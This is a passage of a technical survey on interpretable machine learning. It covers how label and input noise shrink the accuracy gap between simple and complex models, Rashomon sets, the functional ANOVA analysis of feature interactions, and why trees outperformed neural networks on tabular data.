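Boner and colleagues' main theorem is that training on noisy labels with a size penalty of λ picks the same model, in expectation, as training on clean labels with a larger penalty of λ/(1 − 2ρ), where ρ is the fraction of labels flipped. With λ = 0.01 and a fifth of the labels flipped, an extra leaf in a decision tree has to reduce error on clean labels by 1.67 percentage points instead of 1. The result holds for any type of model with a penalty on size, including rule lists and point-scoring systems.

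| Labels flipped | Score of a model that is right 95% of the time | Score of a model that is right 90% of the time | Measured gap | Clean error an extra leaf must remove (λ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 90% | 5 points | 1.00 point |
| 10% | 86% | 82% | 4 points | 1.25 points |
| 20% | 77% | 74% | 3 points | 1.67 points |
| 30% | 68% | 66% | 2 points | 2.50 points |
| 40% | 59% | 58% | 1 point | 5.00 points |

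Even before anyone adds noise, small sparse trees can match opaque models on recidivism and credit data. For four recidivism datasets, Boner and colleagues list the leaves needed as 7 (Amsterdam), 9 (Broward County), 5 (COMPAS) and 10 (the US National Institute of Justice). For four credit datasets, they list 5 (Australian), 4 (German), 5 (GiveMeSomeCredit) and 5 (FICO).

They then flipped up to 30% of the training labels at random. To approximate an average over the noise, they combined 250 noisy copies of each dataset and searched for the best tree on the combined data. The trees lost leaves as the noise rose, roughly as the theorem predicts. On the COMPAS data, with about 5,500 people in the training set, cross-validation had set the penalty per leaf at 0.0077, which means an added leaf must correctly classify about 43 more people. With 20% of the labels flipped, the effective penalty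 rises to about 71 people.

Accuracy on held-out cases with their original labels barely changed, so the leaves that disappeared had added little accuracy on new cases. This is good evidence that small trees are enough for these eight datasets, but weaker evidence about tasks where the extra leaves matter.

The theorem has limits that Boner and colleagues acknowledge. It covers the share of wrong answers but not the smoother losses that most programs minimise, and it assumes every label has the same chance of flipping. It describes an average over possible noise, so a small dataset, which is a single draw, may behave differently. More importantly for the accuracy gap, it compares a dataset with a cleaner copy of itself. The labels in a court's records already contain an unknown amount of noise, and the theorem provides no way to estimate that amount from the data or to compare court records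 with photographs.

The result also depends on penalising complexity. Flipping labels at random brings the models' scores closer together but doesn't change their order. With unlimited data and no penalty for complexity, the best model on noisy labels would therefore be the same as on clean ones, however complicated it was. Analysts penalise complexity because data are limited and large models overfit, which means they fit chance patterns in the training sample that don't recur.

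### From noise to simpler models in four steps

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how limited data and noise together lead analysts to simpler models.

Semenova and colleagues first show that noise makes an error rate less reliable. When each answer is either right or wrong, the variance of the loss is e(1 − e), where e is the model's error. If e is 10%, flipping a fifth of the labels raises the measured error to 26% and the variance from 0.09 to 0.19. On a test of 1,000 cases, the typical random error in the score rises from about 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points. They prove that the variance rises under uniform flips, under flips that are more common for some groups than others, and under noise that mainly affects borderline cases.

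The second step is that higher variance allows more overfitting. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model f in the set of truly good models satisfies

$$L(f)-\hat L(f)\;\le\;\frac{2}{3n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta}+\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta}}$$

Here L is the error on all future data, L̂ the error on the training data, n the number of training cases, |R| the number of good models and σ² the largest variance among them. With 1,000 cases, 1,000 good models and δ = 0.05, a rise in σ² from 0.09 to 0.19 raises the limit on the difference between training and future error from about 4.9 points to 6.8. A higher limit allows a larger difference but doesn't mean that one occurs. Nobody can calculate the limit in practice because the truly good models are unknown.

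In the third step, the analyst notices the overfitting and switches to a simpler class of models. The support for this step is experimental, since it is a claim about what analysts do. Semenova and colleagues added label noise to four real datasets and trained CART trees. As the noise increased, the difference between training and held-out accuracy grew at any fixed depth, and cross-validation selected shallower trees. For boosted trees, cross-validation selected fewer trees as the noise increased. A boosted model with fewer trees may still be far too large to read, so this step leads to simpler models but not necessarily interpretable ones.

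Finally, simpler classes have larger Rashomon ratios, meaning that a larger share of their models are nearly as good as the best. The number of possible models grows extremely fast with size. With ten yes-or-no features, there are 10 ways to choose the question in a tree of depth one, 810 ways to arrange the questions in a full tree of depth two, and more than 3.3 million in a full tree of depth three (if no question repeats on a path). The number of good trees also grows, but more slowly, so their share falls.

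Semenova and colleagues prove this for full trees under two assumptions, which they say usually hold in practice. The first is that the data include enough useless features. The second is that every leaf of every good tree gets clearly more cases right than wrong, by at least 10 cases in 1,000 if the margin for "good" is one point. However, noise makes the second assumption harder to meet, because flipping a fifth of the labels cuts a leaf's lead from 15 cases to about nine.

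The experiments are broader than the proof. They covered 19 datasets and measured the ratio for trees of depth one to seven on 14 of them and for linear models with one to four features on six (one dataset was evidently used for both). The ratio fell as the models became more complex.

Noise also shrinks the gap directly, even if the analyst changes nothing. If a model is two points less accurate than the best on clean labels, flipping a fifth of the labels makes it look only 1.2 points worse. A Rashomon set with a margin of one point therefore includes, on average, every model whose clean error is within 1.67 points of the best. Semenova and colleagues flipped up to a quarter of the labels in 12 datasets and found that the number of good trees of depth four rose on average as noise increased. In nine recidivism and credit datasets with 109 features in total, Boner and colleagues found 15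 features with an AUC within 0.05 of the best, and 27 after they flipped 15% of the labels. Noise moves the AUC of strong features towards 0.5 faster than that of weak ones, so more features come close to the best and more combinations of them make a good model.

Good models also tend to disagree more with each other when the data are noisy. If the best model is wrong 5% of the time and the margin is one point, two good models can differ on at most about 13% of cases on average. If the best model is wrong 30% of the time, with the same margin, the limit is about 45%. In the experiments, disagreement rose with noise on most of the datasets but stayed about level on FICO and one other, perhaps because those were already very noisy. Semenova and colleagues concede that the link between noise and the size of the Rashomon set is "mostly supported by experiments".

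Not all tabular datasets about people have large Rashomon sets. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) randomly sampled linear models for three datasets and checked how many fell within a small margin of the best. On census and health data, most did, even with very small margins. On the German credit data, a substantial fraction did not, even at the widest margin of 0.02.

### Why a large set should contain a simple model

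The packing argument gives conditions under which a large Rashomon set (the set of good models) must include at least one simple model. It extends the covering argument, in which every complex model has a simple one nearby, and shows how the number of simple models grows with the size of the Rashomon set.

Models can be pictured as points along a road, with similar models close together. If every point is within 1 km of a simple model, and the good models occupy a 10 km stretch, that stretch can be divided into five separate 2 km segments. The midpoint of each segment has a simple model within 1 km, so each segment contains at least one, which makes at least five good simple models. A 20 km stretch would contain at least ten. The 2019 paper by Semenova and colleagues proves the general version, in which the segments are balls in a space of functions. The number of balls that fit inside the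 Rashomon set without overlapping is its packing number.

The proof requires two assumptions. The first is that simple models are spread throughout the space of models. If they were all clustered in one region, the set of good models could contain none of them. The second is that the loss changes smoothly, so that a model close to a good one is nearly as good. Rudin and colleagues argue that the first assumption is reasonable for trees, since shallow trees approximate deeper ones and any boosted model is equivalent to some single tree. But that tree may be enormous, so the equivalence alone doesn't guarantee that a readable tree is close by.

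The packing argument doesn't fully fit the four steps. The theorems about label noise use the share of wrong answers, which jumps when a model's score crosses the cut-off, but the packing theorem requires a smooth loss. The last step also concerns the share of good models in a class, which can rise just because the class got smaller, while the packing argument requires the set of good models itself to be large. The relevant evidence for that is the count of good trees on the 12 datasets.

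Boner and colleagues come closer to showing a direct link. They prove that any model which joins the Rashomon set because of label noise is simpler than the best model on clean data, provided that best model does badly enough on the noisy labels. In their experiments on 23 real and synthetic datasets, the trees in the set had fewer leaves as noise rose. However, they score models on error plus a penalty for size. When noise obscures the differences in error, the penalty affects the ranking more, so simple models benefit partly from this scoring rule.

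The theory matches what analysts find in FICO's loan data. Besides the seven-leaf tree, Rudin and colleagues report an additive model with 11 features and no interactions that is 72.3% accurate. The tree is about equally accurate, even though it works entirely through interactions.

### Digits, clothes and brain scans

The experiments described so far add noise to labels. Schulz and colleagues instead studied noise in the inputs. They compared three linear models, including logistic regression, with three deep networks, including convolutional networks, and three kernel methods, which fall between the two. Kernel methods use a fixed formula to measure how similar each new case is to the training cases, and they can draw curved boundaries between groups. Convolutional networks look for the same small pattern at every position in an image.

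Schulz and colleagues trained all nine models on 100 to 8,000 examples from several datasets. Two were standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, each with ten categories. The others came from the brain scans of 9,300 people in UK Biobank, a large medical research database. To match the ten categories, the researchers sorted people into ten groups by age and sex.

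When trained on 8,000 images of digits, logistic regression reached an accuracy of about 89.8%, the best kernel method 95.6% and the best convolutional network 98.6%. For images of clothing, the figures were about 83.9%, 85.6% and 89.1%. The differences were small with few training images and grew as more were added.

On brain scans, nonlinear models lost their advantage over linear ones. Using 164 summary measures of brain structure, the best kernel method classified 37.6% of people correctly, and the weakest linear model 38.3%. On two-dimensional brain slices, logistic regression scored between 36.1% and 37.6%, depending on the direction of the slice, and convolutional networks between 34.7% and 36.5%. Linear models also did about as well as nonlinear ones at predicting reasoning test results, household income and household size. The nonlinear methods were working properly, since they clearly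 beat linear models at predicting the temperature at which materials become superconducting, and convolutional networks beat linear models at detecting cancer in tissue slides.

To test whether noise could explain the difference, Schulz and colleagues returned to the digit images. They reduced each image to eight principal components, a form in which nonlinear models had their largest lead over linear ones, and added random noise to each component. As the noise increased, the kernel models' lead shrank. At the highest noise level, kernel and linear models performed indistinguishably. As with brain scans, accuracy also kept rising slowly with more data instead of levelling off.

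Input noise closes the gap by blurring the boundary between categories. In a small simulation, Schulz and colleagues placed two groups of points on a plane so that the ideal boundary was U-shaped. As they increased the scatter around each cluster, the bend flattened until the ideal boundary was a straight line. A linear model then loses no accuracy, because even a perfect flexible model would have the same boundary.

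This explanation differs from another well-known result about input noise. Semenova et al. and Boner et al. show that, for some linear models, random noise in the features acts like a penalty on large weights. A linear model with smaller weights is simpler in a mathematical sense, but it has just as many terms to read, so the result has little bearing on interpretability.

The digit experiment shows that enough input noise can remove a gap, but it doesn't establish that noise caused the tie on brain scans. Schulz and colleagues call that explanation speculative and suggest that the scans may instead contain few useful nonlinear patterns, or patterns that their methods were badly suited to find. Training set size also matters, because noise raises the number of examples a flexible model needs to outperform a simpler one. In *Scaling behaviours of deep learning and linear algorithms*, a study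 of stroke patients, deep learning did worse than linear methods with 100 patients and better with 900.

### The same brains with an eleven-point gap

*Accurate brain age prediction with lightweight deep neural networks* reports a very different result on scans from the same database. Its network identified a person's sex far more accurately than a linear model did, and the gap was large even with 100 training scans.

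| Training scans | Linear model on regional summaries | Deep network on the whole scan | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83.0% | 90.7% | 7.7 points |
| 1,036 | 86.2% | 97.7% | 11.5 points |
| 4,662 | 87.8% | 98.9% | 11.1 points |
| 9,841 | 88.4% | 99.5% | 11.1 points |

The linear model received only summaries of brain regions, while the network received the whole three-dimensional image. In the study by Schulz and colleagues, the same network design did about equally well, but a linear model given combinations of the original image points came within a percentage point of it. The choice of inputs is the most likely reason the gap differed between the two studies.

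Most of the eleven-point gap for sex therefore comes from summarising the image by region, which discards information that a linear model could have used. A team that only had the summaries might reasonably conclude that the remaining 12% of errors were noise, even though the full scan nearly determines the answer. Outcome noise always depends on the inputs available, and errors that seem random can become predictable with better inputs.

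Differences in inputs don't explain why the two studies disagree about age. *Accurate brain age prediction with lightweight deep neural networks* also gave its linear model data from the full image, and the network still predicted age better at every training size, from 50 scans to 12,949. With only 2,590 training scans, the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with people's real ages, or an R-squared of about 0.78. In the test by Schulz and colleagues, the same network design reached an R-squared of only 0.61 with 8,000 scans, level with the linear model. Ages were equally spread out in the two samples, so Schulz and colleagues may not have got the network's best performance. If so, their tie on age is weak evidence about noise.

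The network's lead may depend partly on UK Biobank. *Generalizable and explainable deep learning for brain MRI* reports that the same kind of network, trained on UK Biobank, classified sex with an AUC of 1.00 within the database but only 0.85 to 0.91 on three outside collections. A linear model's AUC might fall as much or more on new scanners, so the effect on the gap is unknown.

### Chance is different from bad records

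The formula for flipped labels applies equally to outcome noise and label error, but the two have opposite implications for someone choosing a model.

Suppose a hospital has a network that identifies a disease correctly in 95% of patients and a scorecard that does so in 90%. The hospital's records are wrong for one patient in five, so the models score 77% and 74% when checked against them. By that measure, the scorecard appears to make 30 more mistakes per 1,000 patients than the network. It actually makes 50 more, so the errors in the records shrink the gap by 20 mistakes per 1,000 patients.

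Now suppose the records are perfect, but the models predict whether patients will relapse within two years. For one patient in five, chance reverses the outcome that the inputs point to. The network again scores 77% and the scorecard 74%. This time the scorecard really does make only 30 more wrong predictions per 1,000, because chance cancels the network's advantage in the other 20. Outcome noise lowers the accuracy that any model can achieve, and it also reduces how much accuracy is lost by using the simple model.

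The difference between chance and clerical errors also matters in training. Suppose the search keeps a leaf only if it removes more than one point of error. It would keep a leaf that removes 1.5 points on clean labels. With a fifth of the labels flipped, the same leaf appears to remove only 0.9 points, so the search drops it. That is correct if the flips reflect chance in the outcomes themselves, because the leaf would never have improved real predictions by more than 0.9 points. If the flips are clerical errors, dropping the leaf loses 1.5 points of real accuracy.

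Research on noise and simplicity often doesn't distinguish chance in outcomes from errors in labels. Semenova and colleagues motivate their work with chance, such as whether someone leaving prison finds a job, but they also cite reports that between 8% and 38.5% of labels in real datasets are wrong or noisy. If those figures were all uniform label error, a measured gap of 1.7 points would correspond to a true gap of 2 to more than 7 points. Most records probably contain both kinds of noise. An arrest, for example, depends partly on chance and is also an imperfect record of whether someone committed a crime. If police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, the errors aren't uniform, and no single correction factor applies.

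To separate label error from outcome noise, researchers can have experts recheck the labels of a few hundred test cases and compare the models on those cases. If the gap widens on the corrected labels, label error had made it look smaller. Rechecking can't remove outcome noise, so a gap that stays small on well-checked outcomes is better evidence that the interpretable model loses little accuracy.

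### Do problems divide into noisy and non-noisy?

Rudin divides machine learning problems into noisy and non-noisy ones. In noisy problems, such as those in lending or criminal justice, the outcome is partly random even when the inputs are known. In non-noisy problems, among which Rudin counts computer vision and language, the inputs determine the outcome. Complex networks dominate the non-noisy group but, in Rudin's view, "haven't made a dent" in much of the noisy group "because they can't". Rudin concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and simplicity when outcomes are noisy.

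Much of the evidence fits this explanation. The gap is large for digits and clothing, which have clear answers, and smaller for rearrest and loan default, which do not. Stroke severity is a useful test because it combines images with a noisy outcome. *Scaling behaviours of deep learning and linear algorithms* reports that, with 900 patients, deep learning had an R-squared of 0.36 in one group of patients and the linear method had 0.34. In a second group, the figures were 0.31 and 0.29, so deep learning's advantage was only about 0.02 in both groups, even with scans as inputs.

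However, the mathematics does not fully support the claim that the trade-off disappears. With 30% of labels flipped, 40% of the original gap remains, and the gap reaches zero only when the labels are completely random. If the gap on clean labels is large, the remaining gap can still matter. In the Higgs data on particle collisions, for example, even the best models make many mistakes, yet the gap is wide.

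Not all language tasks belong in the non-noisy group either. It is usually clear whether a film review is favourable, but the next word of a sentence is often uncertain. After "she poured herself a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" are reasonable, and no model can reliably predict which one the writer chose. Deep networks nevertheless predict the next word far better than any model a person can read in full. Outcome noise limits their accuracy, but language still has a great deal of structure for them to learn.

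Rudin's category of noisy problems also combines random noise with errors from poor records. The main example is the New York electrical project, whose data included notes typed by dispatchers and information about cables going back to the 1880s. Some of that noise came from bad record-keeping, which the team could repair, unlike pure chance.

The least reliable part of the division is the idea that clean data require complex models. The earlier example of the two switches has no noise, and a small tree predicts it perfectly. Sex can be predicted almost perfectly from a brain scan, and a linear model with suitable inputs comes within a point of a deep network. Low noise makes a large gap possible, but the gap appears only if the outcome also depends on the inputs in a way that simple models can't express. Rudin's argument includes a matching condition for noisy problems, where simple models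 do well only if they can closely approximate the complex ones.

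## Which feature structures can a simple model capture?

A simple model can match a complex one only if it can represent how the features combine. An additive model can fit the effect of a single feature no matter how many times that effect bends, but it cannot represent interactions between features. The functional ANOVA, a statistical method, measures how much of a pattern consists of interactions, which is the part an additive model must miss.

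### Splitting a pattern into effects

The functional ANOVA (ANOVA is short for analysis of variance) writes a function of many features as a sum:

$$F(x) = m + \sum_{j} g_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} g_{jk}(x_j, x_k) + \dots$$

Here $m$ is the overall average, $g_j$ is the effect of feature j alone, and $g_{jk}$ is the joint effect of features j and k beyond their separate effects. The remaining terms cover groups of three or more features.

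When the features are independent, every term can be calculated from simple averages. The term for one value of a feature is the average outcome among cases with that value, minus the overall average. The term for a combination of two features' values is the average outcome among cases with both values, minus the overall average and the terms for each value alone. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) call this remainder a pure interaction effect in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, meaning variation in the outcome that no smaller set of features can explain.

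Suppose two independent features each equal +1 or −1 with equal probability, and

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + c\,x_1x_2 + \text{noise of variance } s$$

With c = 0.5, the average outcomes are:

| | $x_2 = +1$ | $x_2 = -1$ | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = +1$ | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| $x_1 = -1$ | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

The overall average is 0, and each feature raises or lowers the outcome by 1. Those two effects alone would give 2, 0, 0 and −2 in the four cells. The real values differ from these by 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, which is the interaction term.

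For independent features the terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. In this example the total variance is 1 + 1 + c² + s. The best additive model explains the first two parts and loses exactly the share that lies in the interaction:

$$R^2 \text{ lost} = \frac{c^2}{2 + c^2 + s}$$

With c = 0.5 and no noise, the loss is 0.25/2.25, or 11 points of R-squared. If the noise has a variance of 2.25, the loss falls to 0.25/4.5, or 5.6 points, because the noise doubles the total variance while the interaction stays the same size.

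| Strength of the interaction (c) | R-squared lost, no noise | R-squared lost, s = 2.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 points | 5.6 points |
| 1 | 33 points | 19 points |
| 2 | 67 points | 48 points |

In the extreme case, the outcome is just the interaction, y = x₁x₂. Every row and column of the table then averages zero, so the best additive model always predicts zero and has an R-squared of 0, while a model with the interaction term fits perfectly. This is the earlier example of the two switches, where the answer is "yes" when exactly one is on.

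Most interactions come mixed with single-feature effects. For example, an alarm might sound only when two smoke detectors both fire, with each firing half the time, independently of the other. Lengerich and colleagues show that this "and" rule is the two-switch pattern plus an ordinary effect for each input. Each of these three parts accounts for a third of the variance, so an additive model reaches an R-squared of only 0.67. However, if the model only has to answer yes or no, it can count the detectors that fired and answer "yes" at two, which is always right. The variance in interactions therefore overstates the loss on some classification tasks. Changing the scale of the outcome can also remove an interaction. The area of a rectangle is length times width, which is an interaction, but the logarithm of the area is the sum of the logarithms of length and width.

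*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) explains that when features are correlated, an interaction between two of them is still uncorrelated with any effect of either one alone, but the terms no longer all separate cleanly. For example, the interaction may correlate with a third feature. If a health risk depends on the combination of height and weight, and the table also includes waist size, the curve for waist size can capture part of the interaction.

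Correlation between features can help simple models considerably. *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (2023) describes simulations in which the outcome depended on three-feature interactions. When the features were correlated, additive models limited to pairwise interactions sometimes predicted better than boosted trees, because their single-feature and pairwise terms captured part of the three-feature effect.

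### How much interaction do real datasets contain?

Nobody knows the true function behind a real dataset, so researchers usually decompose the predictions of a fitted model instead. Ferrere and colleagues trained boosted trees and neural networks on six well-known tabular datasets, including census incomes, Californian house prices and bicycle rentals. They tried to reconstruct each model's predictions from the effects of single features, adding the effects of feature pairs on some datasets. These reconstructions captured at least 85% of the variance in the predictions. On the census data, single-feature effects alone captured 91% of the variance for the boosted trees and 94% for the neural network.

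These percentages describe the models' predictions, so they miss any interaction that a model failed to learn. But some of the missing variance comes from the rebuilding method, which Ferrere and colleagues deliberately kept simple. On the house-price data, it recovered only 94% of the variance for a neural additive model that has no interactions.

Some datasets need interactions among more than two features. *META-ANOVA* (2024) screened for interactions of up to four features. The method kept many four-feature terms on data about online news articles and images of letters, but discarded the high-order terms as unnecessary on California house prices, German credit and abalone data.

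A model that ignores high-order interactions may still predict well even where they exist, because they are hard to learn. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) compares finding them to looking for a needle in a haystack, where the haystack grows and the needle shrinks as more features interact. A table with 20 features has 190 possible pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 4,845 groups of four. Interactions in larger groups are also harder to estimate reliably, and their true effects are probably weaker. The larger the groups a flexible model searches, the more likely it is to pick up a coincidence.

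### Pairwise terms

If most of the variance that an additive model misses comes from interactions between pairs of features, adding a few of these interactions should recover most of the lost accuracy. An analyst can still plot each pair as a heatmap, with one feature on each axis and colour showing the amount added to the prediction. For instance, a medical model might have a heatmap of age against cancer.

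*Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) tested this on ten datasets. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers on the five classification tasks.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Additive model | Additive model with pairs | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase (spam email) | 6.2 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Gisette | 15.8 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
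| Magic | 17.1 | 14.9 | 13.9 | 12.5 |
| Letter | 27.5 | 17.8 | 8.6 | 6.2 |
| Physics | 30.0 | 28.8 | 28.2 | 28.5 |

On average, adding pairwise interactions to the additive model cut its error by 19% on these tasks and by 16% on the five numerical ones. Random forests had 21% and 17% less error than the additive model. The difference between the additive model and the forest was largest on the letter data, and pairwise interactions closed about four-fifths of it. The rest may reflect the larger groups of features that META-ANOVA found in a dataset of the same name. Boosted trees might have been a stronger benchmark than random forests.

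These models were also hard to read because they included so many pairs. Lou and colleagues used every pair on the datasets with few features and 1,000 pairs on the others. The letter data has 16 features and thus 120 possible heatmaps, and nobody could keep 1,000 in mind. The experiment shows that adding pairs recovers most of the missing accuracy, but a model with ten pairs, which a person could study in an afternoon, might recover less.

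A single heatmap can also mislead. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ appears to have two single effects and an interaction, but it can also be written as (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1, which appears to have no single effects. Two analysts could therefore fit the same function and draw opposite conclusions about whether x₁ matters on its own.

Lengerich and colleagues remove the ambiguity by moving as much as possible into the simpler terms. Their algorithm subtracts the average of each row and column from the heatmap, adds it to the matching single-feature curve, and repeats until every row and column averages zero. This does not change the model's predictions. The averages depend on how common each combination of feature values is, so the same model can have different curves in two hospitals with different patients.

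Some heatmaps are still too intricate to interpret after this step. *BAM* (2026) restricts each pair's effect to an ellipse, so an analyst can read its shape from a few learned numbers. The restriction should make the model easier to explain, but it rules out some patterns that an ordinary heatmap could show.

### Finding the right pairs

With 100 features there are 4,950 possible pairs, and fitting a full heatmap for each is slow. Lou and colleagues' shortcut, FAST, first fits the single-feature curves and records the remaining errors. For each pair, it then cuts each feature's range once, which divides the cases into four groups, and predicts the average remaining error in each group. It tries all positions for the two cuts and ranks the pair by how much the best cuts reduce the squared error. The highest-ranked pairs go into the model.

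FAST easily finds the two-switch pattern that a greedy tree search misses. The single-feature curves predict 0.5 in every case, so the errors are +0.5 when exactly one switch is on and −0.5 otherwise. One cut per switch separates the four cases and removes all the error. But when y = x₁x₂x₃, the errors average zero in every group defined by two of the features. FAST would therefore rank all three pairs at the bottom, and even the best pairwise model would explain none of the variation in y.

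On an artificial function with 11 true pairs and 10,000 rows, FAST ranked ten of them at the top and missed a weak one. It took about ten seconds, while the most accurate method available at the time took almost a week. It did much worse with 100 features, where it needed about a million rows to rank the pairs reasonably well. In the 2023 simulations, models using FAST also lost accuracy when it missed true interactions. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) reviews alternatives, such as starting with all the interactions and applying a penalty that removes most of them.

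*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces TabDistill, which uses an opaque model to choose the interactions for a readable one. It first fits the tabular foundation model TabPFN to the data. For each row, it then hides different combinations of features, records how TabPFN's prediction changes, and identifies the small groups of features that account for the changes. The groups that appear in the most rows become terms in an explainable boosting machine, which makes the final predictions without TabPFN.

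TabPFN may be able to detect interactions that FAST cannot. *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025) reports that the second version of TabPFN seems to have approximately learned parity, which extends the two-switch pattern to any number of switches.

Jia and colleagues compared nine ways of choosing interactions on 79 datasets, each with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten features. For numerical outcomes, with one interaction allowed, TabDistill had an average rank of 1.8 by typical error size, against 3.6 for FAST. With eight interactions, the ranks were 4.2 and 4.9. The gap probably narrowed because datasets with so few features have few important interactions to miss. For classification, TabDistill stayed ahead on accuracy, but its lead in AUC largely disappeared once the model had five or more interactions.

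Ranks do not measure how much accuracy the better choices added. In the one case that Jia and colleagues report in detail, the prices of 1,538 used Fiat 500 cars, the gain was small. With ten interactions, TabDistill's average error was 536, under 1% lower than FAST's 540, and its R-squared was 0.860, compared with 0.851 for FAST.

The models compared also differed in readability, and some of TabDistill's improvement came from using terms that are harder to read. FAST can propose only pairs, whereas five of TabDistill's ten terms joined three or four features. One combined longitude, latitude and model type. Among ordinary cars, the median price was highest in the north-east, but among sport models it was lowest there. An analyst can show this with one map for each model type, but a term joining model, age, latitude and longitude would need a series of maps.

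In a separate comparison of six models on numerical outcomes, the explainable boosting machine with four TabDistill interactions had an average rank of 2.3 on typical error, ahead of boosted trees at 3.3 and behind TabPFN at 1.6. The comparison didn't include an explainable boosting machine with pairs chosen by FAST, so it doesn't show how much of this result is due to TabDistill.

### Why trees used to beat neural networks on tables

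Researchers studied several aspects of feature structure other than interactions while trying to explain why boosted trees predicted better than deep networks on tabular data. The best-known study is *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* by Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022). They compared three kinds of tree ensemble with four neural networks on 45 datasets, mostly with up to 10,000 training rows, and the trees predicted better however long they tuned the networks. They then altered the data to see what changed the ranking.

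One experiment smoothed the training data by replacing each outcome with a weighted average of the outcomes of similar cases. A little smoothing made tree-based models much less accurate on the original test data but hardly affected neural networks. This suggests that the trees had been learning abrupt changes that the networks missed. If a discount starts at age 65, for example, a tree can represent it with a single split, while a network tends to fit a gradual slope.

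Useless columns also reduce the accuracy of some neural networks more than that of trees. When Grinsztajn and colleagues removed the least important half of the features, the accuracy of boosted trees barely changed, so many columns in a typical table seem to carry little information. A ResNet network caught up with the other models as such features were removed, and fell further behind when columns of random numbers were added. A transformer, which at first processes each column separately, was less affected.

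One experiment rotated the feature axes, which replaces each column with a weighted sum of all the columns. For example, a table with columns for age and weight could instead have "0.8 × age + 0.6 × weight" and "0.6 × age − 0.8 × weight". Rotation loses no information, because anyone who knows the coefficients can recover the original columns. Yet it reversed the ranking, putting the networks above the trees and the ResNet above the transformer.

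Rotation lowers a tree's accuracy because a tree splits on one column at a time. "Older than 60" takes one split in the original table, but the same boundary is diagonal in the rotated one, and a tree can only approximate it with a staircase of many splits. The ResNet's accuracy did not change because its training treats all rotations of the data alike. This also explains why the ResNet handles useless columns poorly. It must first learn which directions in the data matter, while a tree can ignore a column.

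### What later studies confirmed and overturned

McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?*, tested 19 algorithms on 176 datasets and concluded that the choice between neural networks and boosted trees mattered less than people thought. On about a third of the datasets, light tuning of one boosted-tree program improved results more than choosing between trees and networks did. Nearly every algorithm, including the linear model and the single decision tree, came first on at least one dataset and last on another, although those two ranked poorly on average, both at about 12th of 19.

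McElfresh and colleagues' findings on feature structure partly agree with the earlier ones. The ResNet again did worse when a table had many features for its number of rows, but neural networks as a group showed the opposite trend. Trees did better on "irregular" datasets, meaning those whose features have skewed distributions or extreme values, such as incomes that include a few millionaires. Grinsztajn and colleagues had used "irregular" to mean abrupt changes in the outcome, so the two results are compatible, but neither confirms the other.

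Neural networks and foundation models have since taken the lead on many tabular datasets. Erickson and colleagues call the choice between trees and networks a false dichotomy, because both contribute to the best ensembles. They did not repeat the smoothing or rotation experiments, so the 2022 explanations could still hold for the networks of that time.

A result from Jia and colleagues suggests that neural networks do not inherently have trouble with abrupt changes. They trained decision trees up to ten levels deep, replaced the labels in an artificial dataset with the trees' predictions, and tested which models could reproduce them. TabPFN, a neural network, reproduced the labels more accurately than the explainable boosting machine. The boosting machine builds its curves from small trees and handles jumps easily, so it was probably limited by the interactions among many features. The labels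 contained no noise, which made the accuracy gap as visible as possible. When the original tree was two or three levels deep, a thorough search would have found a tree of the same size that was readable and matched the labels exactly.

The research on trees and networks offers little direct evidence about interpretability, since nobody can read hundreds of boosted trees. The 2022 study is an especially poor guide to how often simple models suffice, because it excluded as too easy every dataset on which a linear model came within 5% of both a ResNet and boosted trees. The research is still indirectly relevant because rule lists, small trees and additive models also treat one column at a time. They should therefore share the boosted trees' advantage or weakness, depending on whether individual columns are informative.

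### Columns that already carry meaning

Grinsztajn and colleagues note that the features in a table "typically carry meanings individually", as age and weight do. Someone chose those columns because they expected them to matter, and in doing so did part of the modelling in advance.

Whether a pattern contains an interaction depends on how the features are defined. Suppose the outcome is "yes" only when exactly one of two switches is on. An additive model explains nothing if each switch has its own column, but if one column counts the switches that are on, a single curve that peaks at one is enough. Lenders do something similar when they record the ratio of debt to income. A debt of 20,000 dollars is a greater burden on a small income than on a large one, so debt and income interact, but a single curve for the ratio can capture that burden. Similarly, a count of prior convictions summarises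 a long court file in a form that a four-line rule list can use.

*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes the same condition, reporting that pairwise additive models compete with random forests and neural networks on tasks with a moderate number of "semantic" features. The letter data in Lou and colleagues' experiment does not meet this condition. Its columns are measurements of an image, none of which means much alone, and the plain additive model made nearly three times as many errors as the random forest. Pixels and words are even less like features that someone has defined with the outcome in mind.

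Good columns can take years of expertise to design, and the accuracy gap doesn't reflect that effort. Erickson and colleagues tested every model on the existing columns, and they acknowledge that further work on the features could change the ranking. An additive model that trails by two points on such a benchmark may be missing an interaction that a specialist could have turned into a column.

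## How does the gap change with sample size?

A simple model that cannot represent an interaction will miss it however many examples it trains on. A flexible model can learn the interaction, but it needs enough examples to distinguish a real effect from a coincidence. The simple model therefore often predicts better on small datasets, leaving no accuracy gap, but the flexible model can overtake it as the number of examples grows. Tabular foundation models have weakened this pattern because they apply information learned from other tables to each new one.

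### Bias, variance and the crossing point

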